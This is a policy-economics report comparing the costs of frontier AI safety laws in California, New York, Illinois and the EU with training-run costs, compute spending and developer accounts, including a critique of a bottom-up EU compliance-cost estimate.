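# What frontier AI safety obligations cost, compared with what frontier AI development costs

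## What the obligations require and how their cost is measured

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They require these companies to assess whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm, take steps against that harm, protect the models from theft, and tell the public or a regulator what they have done. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties since 2024. For as long as the bills have existed, people have disagreed about what the duties cost and how that compares with what these companies spend on building models.

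*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of California's bill by the State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes both sides of the debate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already follow. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The federal government has opposed all state laws on frontier AI out of concern that they could discourage development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

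These positions differ partly because they compare the cost of compliance with different totals. If compliance cost a developer $5 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 5% of a $100 million training run, 1% of $500 million in annual revenue, and 0.05% of a $10 billion annual budget. The cost estimate also depends on what is included. Some people count only the hours that staff spend on documents, while others add the testing that the documents describe, or the sales lost when a model is released late.

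### The duties now in law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the protocols by which they manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Large developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments. A system card, the document on capabilities and limits that developers commonly release alongside a model, can serve as that report.

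As the Assembly committee noted, the statute only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. It prescribes no tests or passing standard. But once a developer publishes a framework, failing to follow it is a violation, so the developer determines much of its own compliance cost. It can lower that cost by rewriting the framework, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

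Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring its originally heavier terms close to those of California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that, instead of $10 million and $30 million. The requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act still requires faster incident reports than California's law does, and it charges large developers a share of the running costs of a new oversight office. Unlike California's law,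 it gives employees no whistleblower protection.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeats most of California's text and adds a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from their bill. The Illinois penalties match New York's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a required filing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

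Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and keep a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Article 55 also requires evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific measures. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expects most providers to use the Code because other ways of showing compliance may attract closer scrutiny. She is a policy officer at the European AI Office, which oversees the Code. The Code leaves developers less discretion than the state laws do. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must define measurable risk tiers with safety margins, proceed only when they judge the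 risks acceptable, and give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; full duties above $500 million annual revenue | Same thresholds; academic research exempt | Same thresholds | General-purpose model providers; safety duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
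| Testing | Catastrophic-risk assessments under the developer's own framework, including risks from internal use | As in California | As in California | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing; decision on whether risks are acceptable |
| Security | Framework must cover protection of unreleased model weights | As in California | As in California | Digital and physical protection against unauthorised access |
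| Documents | Framework, reviewed yearly; transparency report for each new model | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As in California, with machine-readable summaries, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Model documentation, kept ten years; safety framework; report on each model with systemic risk |
| Reports to authorities | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries | Serious incidents, with deadlines by severity (two days for critical infrastructure) |
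| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | No general audit; external evaluation in some circumstances |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
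| Source | California Legislature | Morrison Foerster | Illinois General Assembly; Morrison Foerster | ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu; Prović |

Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. All three states also require a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is unclear when the Illinois requirement for transparency reports begins, because the Act gives no separate start date for them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the start in 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audit duties as delayed until then.

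The federal government could still override the state laws. Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended a national law that would preempt them, according to CSIS. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York statutes possible prime targets for a legal challenge, and California's has a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by July 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the state ones. Illinois enacted its law that month despite strong opposition from the administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi,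 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### Thresholds by compute and by revenue

Lawmakers have to identify frontier models before anyone knows what those models can do, so they use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the most capable models at any given time have generally been those trained with the most compute. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

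The revenue threshold, unlike the compute threshold, is meant to limit the more expensive duties to companies that can afford them. It is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. A California developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue has few duties beyond publishing a short transparency report, reporting incidents and respecting whistleblowers' rights, and it is not subject to the $1 million penalty clause. For a company that is, one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue counted toward the threshold.

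Neither compute nor revenue is a good measure of danger. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in California after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The group argued that small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that a size test may also cover large firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53 applies its full duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, which addresses the second concern but not the first. Compute thresholds may also become outdated, because more efficient training may let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. The state's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year from 2027.

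The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of the American compute threshold, and it sets no revenue threshold. Prović reported that this presumption would have covered about 33 models in July 2025, although the Code's drafters had in mind 5 to 15 providers. A lower compute threshold brings cheaper training runs under the law, and the cost of the same paperwork is larger relative to the cost of a cheaper run.

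### Four kinds of cost

Administrative cost is the cost of writing, filing, publishing and keeping the documents that a law requires. In California it includes the yearly review of the framework, the quarterly summaries and five years' storage of anything the developer redacts from a published document. In New York and Illinois it also includes oversight fees. Most of this cost is staff time, and little of it grows with the size of a training run.

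The substantive cost is the cost of the testing, safeguards and security themselves. It covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully), and the protection of model weights. The American and European approaches differ more on this cost than on any other. A state framework commits a developer to work that the developer has largely defined, whereas a signatory of the EU Code must meet the state of the art, an outside standard that rises as methods improve.

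Delay cost is the revenue or competitive position that a developer loses by training or releasing a model later. The state laws require no licence or waiting period, and they allow a developer to publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. Under the EU Code, a developer must complete its full risk assessment before release and have its framework ready at least two weeks before release. A developer may also hold a model back because a test reveals a danger. Whether that delay counts as a cost of the law depends on what the developer would have done with the same test result if the law did not exist.

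Legal exposure covers the penalties and lawsuits a developer risks, the cost of defending itself, and the extra caution it takes because of that risk. Its expected size is the probability of a violation multiplied by the resulting loss. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. These maximums are not part of the cost of compliance, because a company that complies does not expect to pay them. The trade associations were concerned about honest errors and asked California to allow at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final law contains no such period.

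### Total and incremental cost

The total cost of an obligation is everything a developer spends on the activities that the law requires. The incremental cost is only the part that it spends because of the law:

incremental cost = spending with the law − spending without the law

A developer's accounts could in principle show what it spends on safety under the law, but nobody can observe what it would have spent over the same period without the law. Every estimate of incremental cost therefore rests on an assumption about what the developer would otherwise have done.

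In an example with invented figures, a developer already publishes a safety framework. It spends $20 million a year on the testing and safeguards described there, and $1 million on writing and publishing. A new law then makes the framework compulsory and also requires incident reports and quarterly summaries, which cost another $500,000. The required activities cost $21.5 million in total, but the incremental cost is $500,000 because the developer was already spending the rest. If it was already doing the added reporting too, the incremental cost is almost zero.

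There is good evidence that the largest developers resemble this example, at least in part. SB 53 includes a finding by California's legislature that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic's letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with approaches similar to its own. Prović describes the EU's required framework as mirroring policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, but with more specific demands, such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. This is evidence that requiring a written framework adds little cost. It is weaker evidence that requiring testing and security adds little cost, since two companies can publish similar documents and spend very different amounts carrying them out.

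Voluntary practice can also change. Anthropic told the committee in a letter that, without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If this pressure would have led the developer in the example to cut its voluntary spending from $21 million to $12 million, the law preserves $9 million of that spending. Its incremental cost is then $9.5 million, nineteen times the earlier figure, although the company does exactly the same work. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because it already bears the expense and benefits from a law that binds its rivals. It was also making a prediction about incentives, and did not measure how far the cuts would go. But assuming that voluntary spending would stay the same indefinitely is also a prediction.

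The choice of baseline also affects the estimated benefit. If a company would have done all the required work anyway, the law costs it almost nothing and adds little to its safety, though outsiders still gain from standardised reports. If the law stops the company from cutting that work, both the cost and the benefit are larger. An advocate who claims that the law has a negligible cost and a large effect on the same company's testing has usually used a different baseline for each claim.

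A developer that already complies with one law has less to do for the next. One that sells in Europe and complies with the EU Code already has most of the framework that California requires, and one that complies in California has the document that New York requires. New York then mainly adds the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement and the fee, and Illinois mainly adds the audit. Adding together estimates that treat each law in isolation would therefore count the same framework several times. Repealing one law would also save less than its full stand-alone cost. Even if Congress preempted all three state laws, a developer that sells in Europe would still need a safety framework there.

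## What frontier development costs, from company accounts and cost models

People usually compare compliance costs with one of four totals. The smallest is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The cost of all R&D compute is larger because it also covers experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models the company never releases. A developer's total yearly spending adds salaries, marketing, legal costs and the computing that serves customers. Capital expenditure on data centres and chips is usually the largest.

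Developers pay for the first three, while cloud companies pay for most of the fourth. OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024 and rented it from Microsoft, which owned the data centres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that Anthropic buys computing power from Microsoft and from two of its own investors, Amazon and Google. Cloud companies recover their capital expenditure through the prices they charge, so adding that expenditure to a developer's cloud bill counts the same chips twice.

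### The price of one training run

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rental price. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate suggested that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It probably took 90 to 165 days, and renting an H100 cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle of these ranges (60,000 chips, 120 days and $2) give 173 million chip-hours and a cost of $346 million. The three lowest values give $130 million and the three highest give $1.2 billion, though the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

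For most other models, analysts have a better idea of the training compute than of the cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves. For the H800, a variant of the H100, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and the same range of rental prices.

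By the same formula, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, costs about $22 million. The ends of the ranges give $120 million to $560 million for the American threshold and a tenth of that for the EU one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would fall within the EU's presumption of systemic risk but below the American threshold.

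These prices fall as hardware improves. Training in a less precise number format raises the H800's peak speed by about half in Denain and Wu's figures, which would cut the cost of a threshold run by a third at the same utilisation. Paperwork costs do not fall as hardware improves, so they make up a growing share of the cost of a threshold run over time.

### Rental price, purchase price and amortised cost

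The $346 million for GPT-4.5 is a rental price, but the cost of the same run can be measured in two other ways. The purchase price is what the owner paid upfront for the chips. The amortised cost is the part of that price that covers the share of the chips' working life the run used.

Suppose each of the 60,000 chips costs $30,000, including networking equipment, and lasts four years. The purchase price is $1.8 billion. A 120-day run uses about 8% of the four years, so its amortised cost is $148 million. The rental price is more than twice that because it also covers the cloud company's electricity, buildings, staff, idle time and profit. A $10 million compliance bill for this model would be 0.6% of the purchase price, 2.9% of the rental price and 6.8% of the amortised cost.

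The purchase price matters to a company that has to raise the money for a cluster before it can train anything. But it overstates the cost of one model, because it covers four years of use and the training run takes only four months. The rental price suits OpenAI in 2024 because OpenAI rented its computing power. None of the three figures includes the salaries of the people who designed the model.

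### How much the final run leaves out

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The estimate includes $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference, which is running finished models for users. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, as 2024's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion as spent in 2024. The total is about $7 billion, of which $5 billion is R&D compute.

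It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of R&D compute. It chose that period to allow for the lag between training and release. If OpenAI instead spread the cost of its research compute over three years in its accounts, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs about 8% of it.

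The underlying documents are also less reliable than accounts, because OpenAI showed them to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a forecast. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses, which imply spending well above $4 billion. This check supports the total but does not test the split between final runs and everything else.

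Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, offer a better test because they had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, or about $32 million. For Z.ai, the share was 12.3% of $216 million in the year to June 2025, or about $27 million. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding Hailuo's training lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total excludes hardware that the company owns.

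Even with those uncertainties, final runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies. Their share of arithmetic operations is probably higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do.

The gap between the cost of the final training run and total research spending also affects competition. A company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning which methods worked for others or by training on a stronger model's output, so the final run makes up a larger share of its development cost than it would for a company at the frontier. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to test the explanation conclusively.

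The listing documents also show what share of their budgets smaller developers spend on computing. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, 45% of it on R&D compute and 15% on staff. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of the year, 59% of it on R&D compute and 23% on staff. Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax's R&D compute over nine months is slightly higher than Denain and Wu's figure for twelve, so the two analyses probably define the category differently and their figures should not be combined.

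### Anthropic's filed accounts

Epoch AI initially had to rely on press reports for Anthropic's spending. The Information had reported a projected loss of $5.2 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implied total spending of $9.7 billion. About $4.1 billion of that went on training and $2.7 billion on inference.

Filed accounts have since replaced these figures. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the US public, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on an early copy of the filing, reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. US securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but part-year figures are normally unaudited.

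The press-based estimate was about 7% too low on computing, but it implied only $2.9 billion of other spending, against $5.3 billion in the accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists a $1.5 billion legal settlement within the 2025 operating loss. That settlement would explain more than half of the difference if the earlier projection left it out. The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from the same kind of reporting, and on this evidence their computing total is more reliable than any estimate of the rest of OpenAI's budget.

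The accounts also show how quickly the denominators grow. Adding each year's operating loss to its revenue gives Anthropic's operating expenses:

| Year | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating expenses | $10 million as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $592 million | 1.7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $3.37 billion | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $12.65 billion | 0.08% |

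The same bill therefore went from noticeable to negligible in two years. Anthropic's operating expenses reached $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's amended filing, reported that computing costs were more than four times as high as in the same months of 2025.

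Some of this growth reflects higher prices, so spending on computing grew faster than the amount of computing. Computing cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (the nine-month total minus the first half). According to CNN Chile, $5 billion of the quarter's costs went to short-term capacity, at significantly higher prices than Anthropic pays under its multi-year contracts.

The cost of a final training run cannot be determined from Anthropic's accounts, because the company manages its computing as one pool and does not publish how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from Anthropic's IPO filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least $4.5 billion in 2025 therefore went to research, model development,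 internal use and free users. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also subtracted an estimate for free users, leaving at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. Some of that is safety research, so the development spending against which safety costs are compared already includes part of the work that a safety law might require.

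No comparable accounts exist for OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for a listing, according to Tom's Hardware, and then postponed it to 2027. The 2024 estimate therefore remains the most detailed public breakdown of OpenAI's computing, but it may be out of date. Gan cites later Epoch AI work in which R&D made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, down from about three quarters the year before.

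### Capital expenditure and long-term contracts

By the time of its amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing. About $70 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, CNN Chile reported. The largest contract that Tom's Hardware lists commits Anthropic to pay Broadcom $161 billion in rent for Google-designed chips. Another commits it to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity.

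These commitments are future payments, spread over up to ten years, that help Anthropic's suppliers pay for chips and buildings, so they are not capital expenditure by Anthropic. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.001% of the $895 billion, and a $1 billion bill would be 0.1%. These percentages are small partly because they divide one year's compliance costs by up to a decade of computing payments. The same $10 million is 0.014% of the $70 billion due within a year.

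Cloud companies' capital expenditure is an even looser comparison, because they build data centres for their own services and for many customers, most of whom train no frontier models. Frontier developers also use much of the capacity they rent to answer users' requests. Inference made up about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. That spending grows with sales, while a safety framework or a quarterly report costs about the same however many people use the model. A boom in demand therefore makes the duty look smaller, although neither the duty nor the cost of developing the model has changed. Cloud companies also do not pay the compliance costs unless they are frontier developers themselves, as Google is.

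### The same bill against each denominator

The table divides a hypothetical compliance bill of $10 million a year by each measure. The last amount is also hypothetical and stands for one large cloud company's yearly investment.

| Denominator | Amount in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models, OpenAI, 2024 | about $500 million | 2% |
| All R&D compute, OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.2% |
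| All compute, OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | 0.14% |
| All operating expenses, Anthropic, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 0.08% |
| Capital expenditure of a cloud company | $100 billion | 0.01% |

When a developer is deciding whether to train and release one more model, the right comparison for safety costs is the cost of the final training run. The developer has already paid for the experiments and cannot recover that money, so it weighs the model's value against the remaining costs, which are the run, the release, and any duties that apply to each new model. The safety costs in this comparison should include only those duties, because a yearly review of the safety framework costs the same whether the developer releases two models or three. Including the review would overstate how much the obligations discourage another release.

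Comparing safety spending with R&D compute shows how much research the money could have bought instead. At $2 an hour, $10 million rents about 570 H100 chips for a year, or 3% of the chip-hours in the GPT-4.5 example. This comparison is relevant to the claim that safety duties slow innovation, because most of the search for better methods happens outside final training runs. It assumes that the developer would have spent the money on research and could have found the chips.

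Whether a developer can afford the duty depends on its total spending and its access to money. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 and still raised $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Such a company can easily pay $10 million, though that does not make the money well spent. Comparing compliance costs with capital expenditure answers the narrower question of whether those costs could noticeably slow data centre construction across the industry. The direct cost is 0.01% of one company's yearly investment, which is too little to have that effect, but a law that delayed or prevented model releases might still reduce demand for data centres.

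## Bottom-up estimates of compliance cost as a share of training cost

To make a bottom-up estimate, an analyst prices the staff time and outside help needed for each task a law requires, then adds up the costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) applies this method to the EU's rules for general-purpose models and divides the total by the investment needed to build a model. Compliance comes to 1.34% of that investment for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, 0.42% at 10^25, 0.22% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.07% at 10^26.

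The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published the analysis in December 2023, as final negotiations on the EU AI Act began. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft because that was the strictest version under discussion, and it intended the result as an upper bound. The EU never enacted that article. Articles 53 and 55 replaced it and added an incident-reporting requirement. The safety duties are now presumed to apply from 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so most of the models behind the 1.34% figure fall outside them.

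### How the estimate works

For a model of 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed the developer would need five extra full-time staff for three months to run internal evaluations. Three were operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two were researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in a relevant Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500.

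The month-long external evaluation costs €92,000. This covers ten days of outside experts' time at $3,000 a day (about €27,600), a month of support from one and a half of the developer's staff (about €34,400), and a flat €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs. The Future Society assumed a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to about €101,000.

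Technical documentation adds €30,000, and a quality management system (the internal procedures a company uses to check and record its compliance) adds €330,000. Both figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which covered high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act's category for uses such as hiring.

The three items total about €824,000, or 1.36% of the €60.7 million investment. The published figure of 1.34% is correct only if the €824,000 is added to the investment before dividing.

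| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €508,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €161,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Compliance bill** | **€0.82 million** | **€0.98 million** | **€1.03 million** | **€1.41 million** |
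| Chips and other hardware | €19 million | €192 million | €413 million | €1,942 million |
| Staff for one year | €41 million | €41 million | €41 million | €41 million |
| Energy | €0.1 million | €0.9 million | €1.9 million | €8.7 million |
| **Investment** | **€61 million** | **€234 million** | **€457 million** | **€1,993 million** |
| Published share | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

Compliance cost grows by about 70% from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, while investment grows 33-fold. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. It also raised the chance of failing the first external evaluation to 50% at 10^25 FLOP and 90% at 10^26. At 10^26, each external evaluation lasts three months instead of one. Documentation costs the same for every model, while hardware costs grow in direct proportion to compute. The steep fall in compliance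 cost as a share of investment therefore comes from how the method scales each item, not from observed compliance costs.

The assumed staff cost matters most for the smallest model. The Future Society took OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022, $89 million, and assumed that half went on GPT-4. It used the resulting €41 million for every size of model, which makes staff 68% of the investment at 10^24 FLOP and 2% at 10^26. A 10^24 FLOP model uses a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, so its team would probably cost less than GPT-4's did. Without any staff costs, the compliance cost at 10^24 FLOP is 4.3% of the investment. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts research staff at 29% to 49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-4. It charges each model for only part of its chips' working life, which raises the staff share, so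 these percentages are not directly comparable with The Future Society's.

### The assumptions behind the bill

The Future Society interviewed experts from AI companies and evaluation organisations but did not explain why it chose five people. It meant the five to add to the voluntary red-teaming that developers already did, so its figure is an incremental cost that depends on that work continuing. The salaries are generous by European standards, since San Francisco pay is two to three times higher. However, they exclude payroll taxes and equity, and the estimate omits the cost of computing power for the evaluations.

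The estimate assumes ten expert-days a month, so about one half-time expert examines a 10^26 FLOP model for three months. A team of ten working full-time for those three months at the same daily rate would cost about $1.9 million per evaluation, or an expected $3.6 million including the 90% chance of a repeat. That would raise the total compliance cost at 10^26 FLOP from about $1.5 million to $5 million, which is still only 0.2% of The Future Society's investment figure.

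The €30,000 flat fee is based on the cost of product certification. The Future Society compared the cost of assessing low-voltage equipment (€4,500), cars (€8,500), medical devices (€10,000 to €50,000) and construction products (€55,000). Certifiers can test electrical equipment against settled technical standards, but The Future Society acknowledged that no standards existed for Article 28b. Assessing frontier AI may also be a different kind of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as a rigorous outside check of its systems, practices and claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Car certifiers rarely have to deal with the problem of giving outsiders that access safely.

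Even so, the flat fee has little effect on total compliance cost, making up about 4% of it. A fee ten times higher would raise compliance cost at 10^24 FLOP from 1.34% to about 1.8% of training cost. The number of experts and how long they work have a larger effect.

The €330,000 for quality management could be too high, because it charges each model the full set-up cost of a system that would cover all of a company's models. But it also leaves out running costs, so it could be too low. SoftwareSeni's *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a software contractor's guide that gives no method for its figures, puts set-up at €193,000 to €330,000 and upkeep at €71,000 a year. At that rate, four to five years of upkeep would equal the €330,000.

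The Future Society's estimate omits the cost of some duties in Article 28b. The draft required developers to reach "appropriate levels" of safety, cybersecurity, interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings) and corrigibility (how readily people can correct it). It also required controls on training data. The Future Society included the cost of the documents and of evaluating these properties, but not the cost of achieving them. It reasoned that developers already did some of this work, such as training models to filter harmful speech. That is a fair reason to leave out existing safeguards, but not new ones that a developer would have to build after failing an evaluation.

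The estimate could miss substantial costs when models fail evaluation. If nine out of ten models at 10^26 FLOP fail their first external evaluation, their developers have to change something before the second. The estimate includes the cost of the second evaluation but not of those changes. It also leaves out the cost of delay. Each evaluation takes three months and most models would need two, so the average model would spend 5.7 months under external evaluation, and Article 28b required compliance before a model went on the market.

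The estimates also leave out legal exposure. Even a developer that complies may hire more lawyers and run more tests than the law requires, to guard against fines. Under the enacted law, the maximum fine is €15 million for a company if 3% of its turnover is less than that, according to Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI*.

The Future Society used its results to argue for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, and expressed "great confidence" that these would not hinder innovation. That position is a reason to check its figures, but several of its choices raise the estimate, such as using San Francisco salaries and assuming some failures. However, the low cost of evaluating and documenting models under Article 28b does not show that the stricter rules it recommended would also cost little, particularly if they concern safeguards and security.

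### Purchase price as the denominator

Hardware purchases make up 82% of the investment at 10^25 FLOP and 97% at 10^26. For GPT-4, The Future Society assumed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or $312.5 million, and added networking and other equipment on the assumption that chips make up 70% of hardware costs. It checked the chip figure against OpenAI's reported spending of over $400 million on computing and data in 2022, 70% of which is $280 million. The two chip figures are close, but that does not justify charging the full price of the hardware to one model.

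The Future Society defended this choice by arguing that capital is the main constraint, since in 2023 cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent for a frontier training run. It expected leading developers to own their chips, though OpenAI was still renting most of its computing power in 2024.

The Future Society's other defence was that compliance, like hardware, is an investment. Good compliance improves a company's reputation and helps it sell to businesses, so the estimate ignored the value that both the hardware and the compliance work retain after the model's release. These values are unlikely to be equal. The developer can use the chips to train its next model, or sell them. It can reuse a quality management system, but it has to run new evaluations for the next model.

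Purchase price also has a weakness as a measure of training compute, because the same run can use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its theoretical speed. Finishing in 90 days requires about 3,200 chips, and finishing in 180 days requires half as many. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives prices of $25,000 to $35,000 per card, excluding the server. At $30,000 per card, the faster run needs $97 million of chips and the slower one $49 million. The compliance cost for a run of this size is about $1.07 million, at the exchange rate that The Future Society used for expert fees. That is 1.1% of the chip price for the faster run and 2.2% for the slower one, although the training and the compliance work are the same.

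### The same bill at rental prices

The rental price avoids this problem because it charges the run only for the hours it uses. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the calculation for 10^25 FLOP is:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

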